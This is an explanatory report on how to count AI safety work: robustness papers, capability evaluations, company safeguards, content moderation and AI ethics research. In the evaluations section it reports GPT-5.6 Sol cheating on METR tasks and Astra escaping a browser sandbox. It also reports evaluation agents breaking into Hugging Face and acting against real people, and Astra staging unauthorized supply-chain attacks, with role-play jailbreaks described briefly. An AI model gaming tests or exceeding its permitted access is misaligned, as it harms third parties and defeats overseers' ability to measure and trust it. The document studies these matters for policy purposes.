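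The same essay contains much of the case against counting this literature. FAR.AI called image classification "a poor proxy for transformative AI" and the field relatively crowded, and advised people to be selective about joining it. It was more enthusiastic about designing safety methods that still work when some of the helpers fail. It also warned against treating "safety" and "adversarial robustness" as the same thing. Critch instead objected that robustness research speeds up product releases.

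Toner and Acharya's CSET study shows how large the literature on attacks had already become. They searched clusters, which are groups of papers that cite each other, and found 42 AI clusters in which at least 5% of the papers used terms such as "adversarial example" or "reward learning". They then read titles and samples of abstracts, and kept eight clusters containing 15,197 papers.

| Topic | Clusters | Papers | Relevant to safety, by their samples |
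|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | about 5,600 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | about 4,200 |
| Learning goals from people | 3 | 4,039 | about 2,500–2,900 |

The last column shows each cluster's size multiplied by the share of sampled papers that Toner and Acharya judged relevant. The figure for learning goals from people is a range because Toner and Acharya published two different shares for two of those clusters. One robustness cluster of 4,406 papers was almost entirely about adversarial examples. Toner and Acharya suggested that the topic's prestige may have led researchers to neglect related problems.

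The study can't show whether that happened. Its search terms included "adversarial example" but not "distributional shift", so it was much better at finding work on the popular topic than on one of the problems that researchers may have neglected. The figures are also old. When the study came out in 2022, the underlying map had already changed so much that the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form.

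The objection that industry would pay for this work anyway is stronger for reliability than for resistance to attack. A company loses customers as soon as its product makes too many mistakes, but it can ignore a weakness until someone exploits it. In 2023 FAR.AI wrote that people were mostly not yet losing large sums to attacks on AI, and expected the incentive to prevent attacks to grow as companies deployed more profitable systems. There are signs that it has grown, since AI Frontiers' *Adam Gleave*, a biography of FAR.AI's chief executive, says that FAR.AI tests models for OpenAI before release and for governments afterwards. Some security work may therefore begin to fail the counterfactual test.

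### Separating accidents from attacks

Some researchers would put most of the literature on attacks in a separate field. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding intentional attacks. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, which Bob can recalculate to check for changes caused by noise on the line. Eve can still alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match, so to protect against her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Accidents and attacks therefore call for different methods, and often for different experts.

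Lin and colleagues classify changed conditions, bias and the risk of human extinction under safety, and adversarial robustness, tampering with training data and model theft under security. If Toner and Acharya followed this distinction, removing only the cluster on adversarial examples would cut their total by 29%, from 15,197 papers to 10,791.

Jailbreaks are hard to classify as either safety or security. Suppose a user gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent by asking it to play a chemistry teacher in a story. The user is deliberately getting around a safeguard, and Lin and colleagues list jailbreaking under security. But they also list avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" as a safety goal, and RLHF as a way to pursue safety. If the chatbot had answered a direct request, the failure would have belonged to safety. Training the chatbot to refuse both the direct request and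 the disguised one therefore belongs to both fields.

Lin and colleagues accept that misuse often belongs to both safety and security. An estimator can likewise mark jailbreak research as both and count it once. If each paper had to go in one field, both totals would depend on whether researchers happened to write about attackers or about harmful answers.

The distinction also puts FAR.AI's main concern, that training can expose flaws in a reward model, under safety, even though researchers study it with the methods they use for attacks. The attackers Lin and colleagues have in mind are people, such as hackers, criminals and state agents, and no person is attacking when training exposes a flaw. An estimator who tried to remove security research by deleting every paper containing the word "adversarial" would also delete some of the robustness work most relevant to advanced AI.

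### Reliability papers under the name of governance

Strauss and colleagues use another label, "AI governance research", for the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that they identified in a set of 9,439 papers on generative AI. The papers come from five companies and six American universities and date from January 2020 to March 2025.

They began with papers whose titles or abstracts contained at least one term from a list that included "safety", "robustness", "testing" and "evaluation". This removed about half of the collection. A language model then rejected about two-thirds of the remaining papers and sorted the others into eight categories:

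- testing and evaluation
- alignment
- risks and model traits after release
- ethics and bias
- safety of AI agents
- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

There is no separate category for robustness. Work on whether a model still works after minor changes goes under testing and evaluation, while work on attacks and stolen weights goes under privacy and security, along with methods for protecting personal data. Each paper has only one category, so an estimator can't count robustness papers by adding categories together. Testing and evaluation also includes measuring what models can do, so some of those papers may be ordinary product research.

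The name "governance" could mislead someone adding up several sources. Only one of the eight categories is about policy, so anyone who treated all 1,178 papers as policy papers and added them to a technical total would count many technical papers twice.

The size of the collection also depends on how papers shared between institutions are counted. Strauss and colleagues give a second set of figures, in which a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counts as half a paper for OpenAI. A paper with some authors outside the 11 institutions then counts as less than one paper, so the total falls from 1,178 to 693. The share of safety and reliability papers changes little, from 12.5% to 13.6%.

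### Three rules for deciding what to count

An estimator can avoid most of these arguments over names by judging each project by its content. Under a **threat** rule, a project counts if it addresses a failure that would defeat a safeguard on a very capable model or let someone steal that model. Under a **system-type** rule, only research on general-purpose models counts. Under a **carry-over** rule, a project counts if there is evidence that its results hold for general-purpose models, whatever system the researchers used. The table applies the three rules to six invented projects of one FTE each.

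| Project | Threat | Type of system | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense against invisible changes to photos | No | No | Not shown |
| Attack on a superhuman Go program | No | No | Arguable |
| Reward model that is harder to fool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speech recognizer that warns when a room is too noisy | No | No | Not shown |
| Protection of a general-purpose model's weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
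| Fewer invented facts in a chatbot's answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| **FTEs** | **2** | **3** | **3 or 4** |

The threat rule suits a narrow definition best. It should cover accidents as well as attacks, because a monitor can also fail on behavior unlike anything in its training data. Amodei and colleagues warned that safety checks of this kind may fail silently. The estimator still has to decide whether to count work on preventing the theft of model weights, which the Future of Life Institute's definition includes and the IAPS study excludes.

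The system rule is the easiest to apply, since a title or abstract usually names the kind of model. But it counts work on making chatbots more accurate, which companies would pay for anyway. It is particularly bad for measuring growth, because few researchers had general-purpose models to study before about 2020. The rule would exclude nearly all earlier robustness research, including the Hendrycks papers on degraded images, so the field would seem to have appeared within a few years.

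Judging papers by carry-over treats old and new work more fairly, but the evidence often appears years after publication. The method therefore works best on a sample of older papers, with a provisional figure for the latest two or three years.

Under a broad definition all four kinds of work can count, but reliability needs a limit, or it will include most product development. FAR.AI's advice to focus on the gap between average and worst-case performance provides one. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time on normal inputs and 50% of the time on difficult ones. Raising these figures to 95% and 55% leaves the gap at 40 points, so it is better to treat that work as capabilities research. Raising only the lower figure, to 70%, halves the gap and counts as robustness. The estimator should also check that performance on difficult inputs has improved, because a method could halve the gap just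 by making the system worse on normal ones. Defenses often do reduce performance on normal inputs. The image defense that FAR.AI described, for example, was right on 84% of unaltered pictures, a level ordinary classifiers had reached four years earlier.

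## Capability evaluations, safeguards and content moderation

Many people try to limit the harm AI systems do without designing or training any themselves. They test new models for dangerous abilities, block customers who try to misuse them, or take down harmful material after someone has posted it. Testing for dangerous abilities best fits a narrow definition of safety, and ordinary content moderation fits it least. Moderation also employs far more people than the specialist field, so moderators can make up most of an estimate even if only a small share of them are counted.

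### What a capability evaluator does

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as assist a cyberattack. The evaluator decides which harm to test for, then builds tasks that require the relevant ability. In the next step, called elicitation, the evaluator gets the model's best performance by giving it suitable tools, instructions and computing time. The evaluator usually runs each task several times, checks for cheating and technical faults, and compares the results with those of earlier models or human experts.

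The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test single skills, so AISI also had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

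AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. It drew no conclusion about well-defended networks, because nobody was defending the simulated network and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this failure revealed little about the model's skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that, a month later, a newer version completed this simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Results also depend on how much computing the evaluator pays for, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit.

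Companies often cite a model's failure on a capability test as evidence that it is safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) examines this reasoning in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Many safety cases assume that if a model does not show an ability in testing, it probably cannot use that ability to cause harm.

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. The model cheated on so many tasks that the result depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. When METR (2026) discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider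 any of its figures a robust measurement.

### How results affect a company's decisions

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve AI companies. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections. Nine also give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

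OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can approve or reject, so test results do not automatically determine the decision.

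Based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out in August 2026 that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported this and announced a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at the Critical level on September 1. By then OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen protections.

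### The case for counting evaluations

Astra is a good example of an evaluation leading to a restriction. OpenAI says the pause announced on August 7 was a response to the test results, though it also had another reason for caution, since its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the evidence about Astra.

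*What Is AI Safety?* treats evaluation as part of the field because people need to understand how a system behaves before they can prevent it from doing harm. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that without trustworthy evaluations, lawmakers have to rely on cruder signs of danger when they decide which models to restrict. Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that even bad evaluations give some information, especially to readers who understand what the evaluator tested.

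Evaluation also does fairly well on the counterfactual test. Leicht distinguishes safety-focused evaluation from commercial assurance services, which test for a narrower range of problems and have paying customers. Safety-focused evaluators depend more heavily on grants and government support, so a large part of their work would probably stop if funders lost interest in safety.

### The case against counting them

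Measuring a danger reduces it only if someone acts on the result. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that outside evaluators lack the regulations they need to be effective. The adviser knew of no model that a company had blocked, postponed or constrained because of an external evaluation.

Astra does not clearly refute this, because OpenAI's own evaluations led to the pause. Mythos Preview does not refute it either, because AISI published its results only after Anthropic had announced the model. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI's findings strengthen safeguards and help companies decide about releases, but the government is describing its own institute. The usual case for companies' in-house tests is also disputed. Stein-Perlman, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly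 don't support their claims*, does not expect the results to change companies' safeguards or release decisions much.

Commenters on the ControlAI adviser's essay replied that relevant laws do exist, including California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess whether their models could pose a catastrophic risk. This requirement is weaker than the compulsory outside audits the adviser has in mind. Another commenter argued that lawmakers can pass stricter rules more easily if capable testers already exist, which is a reason to build evaluation capacity before anyone is required to act on the results.

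Critics also object that evaluations can make dangerous models look acceptable. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR's main measurement failed, but it still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this judgment on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the general trend in AI progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* remarked that METR devoted a good part of its short summary to reassuring readers. Companies' own reports can have a similar effect. Stein-Perlman found that these reports usually do not explain why their results, which often seem strong, indicate that a model is safe.

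Alarming results can also be useful to companies. Leicht notes that evidence of a dangerous ability is also evidence of an impressive one, and that people may learn to ignore warnings if nothing comes of them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that skeptics complained Anthropic was exaggerating the danger.

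Evaluators do not always help the companies' image, though. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model. Less than four weeks later, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach a target through software or services it relies on. OpenAI had used different tests, so both findings may be correct.

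Developers may also learn from evaluators how to get more out of their models. AISI has shown that raising an AI agent's compute limit changes how capable it appears, and it has released some of its testing tools publicly. METR's time-horizon tasks measure software skills, which customers pay for. Tests can also do harm themselves, as in the Hugging Face break-in. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

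### What evaluators add to the total

Most of these objections concern whether evaluation does any good. As with RLHF, however, work can be about safety even if it fails. The overlap with ordinary product testing is a better reason to exclude some evaluations. A reasonable rule is to count an evaluation if its tasks address a specified serious harm, or if someone will use the result to decide whether to restrict a model. A coding benchmark that a company runs only to compare its product with a competitor's would not count.

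The 2025 headcount includes 31 technical FTEs at METR, 19 at Apollo Research and 50 at AISI. These 100 FTEs are 16% of the 620 active technical FTEs. Removing them all would lower the overall total from 1,109 to 1,009, but these organizations do more than test capabilities. AISI also tests safeguards, develops ways to control untrustworthy models and funds alignment research, including 60 projects it announced in February 2026. If 40 of the 100 FTEs do work like this, excluding capability evaluation would lower the total by 60, to 1,049.

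The decision affects growth more. The headcount lists all three organizations as founded in 2023. Its author had estimated about 300 technical FTEs in 2022, so if the two estimates are comparable, these three account for nearly a third of the increase to 620. A donor who wants to know how many people are developing ways to make AI safer should therefore ask for a separate count of evaluators, especially when looking at growth over time.

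### Safeguards at AI companies

Safeguards limit what people can do with a model and what the model can do on its own. All twelve policies in METR's comparison include safeguards for models in use.

OpenAI describes several layers of protection for Astra. Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers look for signs of misuse, and OpenAI also investigates suspicious activity afterwards. It applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk and monitors them across a wider context. Red-teamers search for jailbreaks, and OpenAI then checks that its defenses stop the ones they found.

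In OpenAI's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attackers will try other methods, but the safeguards are meant to reduce harm directly. They are also easier than RLHF to tell apart from product improvement, because they often make the product less convenient. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

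As with harm avoidance in post-training, a donor applying the counterfactual test might exclude safeguards that a company would pay for anyway, such as routine fraud prevention, but count protections beyond what customers, insurers or the law require.

AI companies organize this work differently. In August 2025, Anthropic described its Safeguards team as including specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. In 2024, Google DeepMind's researchers described one team doing safety training for the company's Gemini models and another working on the safety of AGI. OpenAI uses classifiers to guard against misuse by customers and to check Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorized behavior. People with similar skills may therefore work on preventing misuse by people in one project and unauthorized behavior by the model in another.

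An estimator can sort this work by the harm it addresses. A narrow count would include safeguards against biological weapons, major cyberattacks and models that evade human control, but leave out most work on spam, small-scale fraud and offensive jokes. A broad count would include all of this work, as long as the harm came from an AI system. The estimator needs to count people who build monitoring software for both kinds of harm as a fraction or on a separate line, as with members of a post-training team.

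The 2025 headcount lists all 40 of Anthropic's technical FTEs under interpretability because it allows only one category per organization. Some of the 40 may work on safeguards, but the headcount probably omits many safeguards staff. If it omits 50 people working on severe misuse at each of three large companies, adding them would raise the total by 150, or about 14%.

### Three kinds of content moderation

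Trust and safety is the company function that enforces rules on users and content. At a social media company, its staff write the rules and investigate networks of fake accounts. Software compares uploads with known illegal images and looks for posts that may break the rules. Human moderators review some of the unclear cases and users' appeals.

Generative AI has brought some content moderation work together with model safeguards. A chatbot company has to consider both what users ask for and what its model produces, so the same team may write the usage rules, run the filters and close accounts. The overlap also appears in companies' safety policies. According to METR, Cohere's policy covers child sexual exploitation and malware, while many other companies' policies focus on weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. AISI, which is better known for testing dangerous capabilities, also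 works on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

An estimator who wants to include trust and safety should separate three kinds of moderation:

- **Moderation of AI outputs** stops or removes harmful material that an AI system produced. A filter that prevents an image generator from making sexual pictures of a real person is an example. This fits most broad definitions, but a narrow one would include it only for outputs that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as instructions for making a biological weapon.
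- **Moderation that uses AI** relies on software to find harmful material, including posts that people wrote themselves. Using a classifier to remove human hate speech is not AI safety work, because the harm comes from people. Stopping that classifier from wrongly deleting posts in a particular dialect can count under a broad definition, because there the AI system itself is doing harm.
- **Moderation unrelated to AI** includes a person deciding whether another person's photograph breaks a rule on nudity. Even the broadest definition of AI safety excludes it.

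Suppose a moderator at a social network removes a fake video that someone made with another company's AI system. She is moderating AI output, even though her employer did not build the system. But she may not know how the video was made, and she might apply the same rule to a fake made with ordinary editing software.

The share of moderators' cases that involve AI-made material can change while their job stays the same. Suppose it rises from 2% to 10% for a team of 1,000 moderators. If each case takes the same time, the team's contribution to a broad count of AI safety work rises from 20 to 100 FTEs with no new staff. An estimator should report this increase separately from growth due to hiring.

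### How moderators change the total

Mark Zuckerberg told a US Senate committee in January 2024 that Meta had around 40,000 people working on safety and security. This group included more than content moderators, and most of its work was not specifically about AI. At the same hearing, TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, gave a similar figure for his company's trust and safety staff.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report how many people moderate content for their European services, broken down by language. In the first reports, in 2023, TikTok gave a figure of 6,125 and X gave 2,294. Together, that is more than seven times the 2025 headcount of AI safety staff. Adding up the language figures can count moderators who work in several languages more than once. The moderator figures are more than two years old and should not serve as current staffing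 figures, but they show how much including content moderators could change an estimate of the field's size.

The next table adds different shares of Meta's 40,000 people to a specialist field of 1,100 FTEs, assuming that everyone at Meta included in the total worked full time. The 1% and 10% shares are illustrative, since Meta's total does not show how much of the work concerned AI.

| Share of Meta's staff counted | FTEs added | Total |
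|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 1,100 |
| 1% | 400 | 1,500 |
| 10% | 4,000 | 5,100 |
| All | 40,000 | 41,100 |

Counting even 1% of moderators raises the total by more than a third. If the estimator counts all of them, the original 1,100 specialists make up less than 3% of the field, and a cut of 2,000 moderators would more than cancel the increase from doubling the number of specialists.

A narrow count should exclude general trust and safety staff and include only people who work on severe misuse of AI or on models acting without authorization. A broad count should list moderation of AI outputs separately, with an explanation of how the estimator calculated its share of all moderation work. Without company time records or a sample of moderators' cases, a range is better than a single figure. Trust-and-safety budgets call for the same caution because they also pay for a great deal of work unrelated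 to AI.

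## Fairness, AI ethics and responsible-AI programs

Researchers in AI ethics often look for harm that shows up only across many decisions, such as a credit-scoring model that turns down more good borrowers from one ethnic group than from another. A broad definition of AI safety includes most of this research, while a narrow one excludes nearly all of it. Using the broad definition can double a count of papers, because the ethics literature at the main AI conferences is about as large as the safety literature.

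### What the work consists of

To measure bias, an auditor compares a system's results for different groups of people. Suppose two groups each contain 100 applicants who would repay a loan, and a model rejects 10 in the first group and 25 in the second. The error rate for all 200 is 17.5%, which does not show that the model rejects these applicants two and a half times as often in the second group.

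*Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025) describes a test of 14 models that match pictures with words. Researchers showed the models photographs of faces and recorded the labels they chose. Training on 2 billion images instead of 400 million made the models less likely to mistake people for animals, but it made the larger models up to 69% more likely to label Black and Latino men as criminals.

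Other work produces documents and procedures. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, gives examples. For transparency, a city publishes a plain description of the model it uses to prioritize inspections. For accountability, a platform names the person responsible for its recommendation system and sets up a way to compensate users. For privacy, a messaging app tells users how to keep their data out of AI training.

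Many companies handle such matters through a responsible-AI program, but few of the people involved specialize in fairness. In a McKinsey survey reported by Stanford HAI, 17% of organizations gave dedicated governance staff the main responsibility for AI governance in 2025, up from 14% in 2024. Larger shares gave it to information security (21%) or to risk and compliance (19%). The AI Index's highlights describe the 17% as growth in such roles, which seems to be a mistake, and neither version measures the number of people in them.

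In the same survey, 71% of organizations were working to reduce inaccuracy and 61% to reduce cybersecurity risks. Only 22% were working on equity and fairness, down from 29% a year earlier. A count of staff in company responsible-AI programs would therefore probably include many people doing quality control and ordinary IT security.

### Two communities and their dispute

People who study bias and people who study catastrophic risk mostly come from different backgrounds. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared machines far more intelligent than people. They also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. They trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science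 and technology.

When a system does harm, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers tend to look at the institutions and past inequalities behind the data. To gather evidence, safety researchers often attack a model to see how it fails, whereas ethics researchers audit how deployed systems treat people.

Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments that keep the ethics and safety communities apart. Ethics researchers complain that speculation about extinction draws talent, money and attention away from people AI is already harming. Safety researchers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. Prominent scientists have intensified the dispute. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told *Rolling Stone* that digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination.

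These are mostly disagreements about priorities, and an estimator doesn't have to resolve them. Someone can think bias research deserves less money than it gets and still count it as safety work.

### Measuring the divide

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate the safety and ethics communities are. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conference venues: four in machine learning, five in language processing, and three devoted to ethics, fairness or secure and trustworthy AI. They then drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". Only 11,831 of the papers contained any of these keywords.

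The keywords alone were unreliable. In a test on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled by hand, the safety list wrongly flagged 41.3% of the papers it should have passed over, and the ethics list 56%. They therefore had a language model read each title and abstract and reject papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. Two human readers agreed with the model on 109 and 113 of 120 decisions. This left 6,442 papers, each with a score:

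safety score = safety keywords found / all safety and ethics keywords found

Papers with a score of 1 counted as pure safety (2,874 papers), and those with a score of 0 counted as pure ethics (2,959). The other 609 were mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored authors similarly, based on all their papers, and dropped anyone with only one paper in the set, which reduced the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between two people from the same group.

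That figure needs careful interpretation because it measures the separation between groups that are defined by keywords. "Human-in-the-loop" is an ethics keyword and "scalable oversight" a safety keyword, although both concern people supervising AI systems. Two teams with very similar projects could end up in different groups because they chose different words.

The study also labels authors using the same papers that link them. If two people write about reward hacking together, the paper moves both toward the safety group and then counts as a collaboration within it. So part of the 83.1% would appear even if researchers chose their co-authors without regard to community. Roytburg and Miller found their result well above chance when they compared it with networks whose labels were randomly shuffled. But shuffling also breaks the connection between a shared paper and a shared label, so this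 check can't show how much of the result comes from the method.

Taken literally, the definitions would make the figure 100%. A pure safety author has no paper with an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author has none with a safety keyword, so the two could never have written one of the 6,442 papers together. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have counted some mixed authors as safety or ethics authors, but they don't explain how. This matters because 51% of the 4,564 authors are mixed. A better test would classify coauthors by papers other than the one they wrote together, or ask them which group they belong to.

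Their other results point to a milder separation. A chain of at most five co-authorship links connects 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% expected by chance. But such chains connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers are not closely connected to each other either. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, since 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. With shuffled safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration has little to do with the division between the fields.

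The study also leaves out journals, preprints, company reports and the 2025 proceedings of ICML and NeurIPS, two of the largest conferences. Its paper counts are more useful than its 83.1% figure for estimating the size of the field. Adding a safety total from one source to an ethics total from another can count some papers twice. If both totals included the study's 609 mixed papers, the sum would be 7,051 instead of 6,442.

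Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, chose papers by source rather than by keyword. Their ethics set is all 1,770 papers published since 2018 at the two main AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. Their safety set is 1,780 papers from an earlier review, 35 laboratories and other organizations, and individual researchers. The totals are almost equal because of how they collected the papers, so they are not evidence that the fields are the same size. Sorting papers by source is close to an affiliation test, and it counts a paper on human extinction as ethics if it appeared at AIES.

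Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers mostly dealt with injustice and harms that had already occurred, while safety papers mostly dealt with risks that more capable systems might bring. The two sets still overlapped a good deal, since both raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

### Reasons to include ethics work

AI systems already cause serious harm of the kind ethics researchers study. Reuel describes a woman whom a British shop's facial recognition system wrongly identified as a shoplifter. Staff searched her in public and banned her. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) and Serena Oduro of the Data & Society research institute cite a health algorithm that led to too few referrals for Black patients. If safety means keeping AI from hurting people, these cases seem to count as safety problems.

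The methods overlap as well. Roytburg and Miller suggest that interpretability tools from safety research could help ethics researchers audit models, and that ethics researchers' methods for consulting the public could help decide which values a model should follow. Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and deny that there is a principled line between the fields. Companies also differ on where to draw the line. Most of their frameworks for severe risks have no provision for discrimination, according to Silva, but NVIDIA's sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee for review, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

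An estimator who uses a threshold based on the size of the harm should say whether it applies to one event or to the total. Suppose an algorithm slightly worsens the care of a million patients, and 2,000 of them die early as a result. No single event would look like a catastrophe, but the total toll would exceed that of many attacks that a "large-scale harm" definition covers. The distinction doesn't matter for a definition limited to existential risk, because 2,000 deaths would fall far below its threshold either way.

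### Reasons to keep it separate

The strongest practical reason to count fairness work and AI safety work separately is that one can seldom substitute for the other. An audit of a hiring system does not show whether a more capable model would resist being shut down, and most people who do such audits would need new training to find out.

Ethics and safety work also have separate funding streams, according to Roytburg and Miller. In the conference tracker's data, 120 safety papers acknowledge Coefficient Giving under its old name, twelve times as many as acknowledge any other philanthropic funder.

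People worried about extinction usually add that a combined total hides how little work addresses that risk. Ethics researchers could make the same objection about their own subjects. Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety grew from about 35 papers (0.5%) in 2020 to about 1,290 (6.4%) in 2025. Only 254 papers focused on race over the whole period, so a combined total would have risen steeply even if research on racial harm had stopped.

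Some of Silva's contrasts between ethics and safety papers depend on how the two classes were defined. The language model had to put each paper in one class. Discrimination counted as ethics, while misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk counted as safety. Silva reports that 78% of ethics papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 11% of safety papers, and that no safety paper makes race central. But under these definitions, a paper mainly about racial discrimination would normally be classed as ethics, even if its authors considered it safety research. Only 3 of the 254 papers on race describe racial harm in safety terms, a finding that depends less on the classification.

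It makes sense for a narrow count to leave out ethics work unless it bears directly on catastrophic risk, and for a broad count to list safety, ethics and their overlap separately. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that important problems can be neglected when the safety and ethics communities divide the work between them, so the overlap needs its own line.

### Whether ethics researchers want the label

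Ethics researchers who are counted as safety researchers may also not see their work that way. Timnit Gebru, who helped document racial and gender bias in facial analysis, wrote a *Wired* essay whose title warns of a "dangerous brand of 'AI safety'". In a later paper, Gebru and Émile Torres traced the safety movement's intellectual roots to eugenics. People who accept that history may well refuse to tick "AI safety" on a survey, whatever they study.

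Some critics of the movement still accept the word "safety," however. Silva endorses the eugenics argument and calls anti-Blackness catastrophic, but argues that safety is impossible while anti-Blackness goes unaddressed. Silva is therefore demanding a change in what safety covers. Silva did the research on a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics, so even a sharp critic of the field may be willing to work under the name "AI safety."

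An estimator can respect both positions by classifying work rather than people. A category such as "research on harms from AI systems" can include Gebru's work without implying that she belongs to the safety community. A survey that asks people whether they work on AI safety should also ask what they study. Otherwise, its results will reflect people's opinions of the movement as well as their occupations.

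### How existing counts treat it

ETO counts research on bias but not most privacy research. Within fairness, it includes research on getting AI systems to follow a specific idea of fairness but excludes arguments about which idea is right. For example, a paper on training a lending model to approve two groups at equal rates would count, but a paper arguing that lenders should do this probably would not. ETO also excludes work on producing training data responsibly unless it directly affects how the system behaves. The conference tracker excludes ethics and fairness from its safety total.

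The AI Index treats safety as one part of responsible AI, which Stanford HAI defines as practices and governance meant to ensure that AI systems are "safe, fair, and beneficial" and perform as intended. ETO instead treats fairness as one part of safety. Adding the two totals would count many papers on both subjects twice.

Stanford HAI's latest count is 1,521 responsible-AI papers at six conferences in 2025, up 19% from 1,278 in 2024. It found them by keyword and tracked four topics:

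- security and safety: 641 papers
- fairness and bias: 462
- transparency and explainability: 405
- privacy and data governance: 248

These counts add up to 1,756 because a paper can have more than one topic. Removing everything under security and safety leaves 880 papers, which is closer to what people mean by "responsible AI" when they contrast it with safety.

Stanford HAI's count is probably too low. Its keywords matched only 55% of the 2025 papers at AIES and 67% of those at FAccT, although both conferences exist for this kind of research. Roytburg and Miller's filters kept more than 90% of the papers from each conference over a longer period. Silva collected 238 AIES papers and 206 FAccT papers for 2025. If all of them belonged in the count, Stanford HAI would have missed roughly 175, and the total would be nearly 1,700. Reuel notes that privacy papers also appear at specialist security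 conferences, which the AI Index doesn't search.

National figures are even less reliable. Both editions give a 2024 total of 1,278 papers, but Reuel attributes 669 of them to the United States, while Stanford HAI attributes 788.

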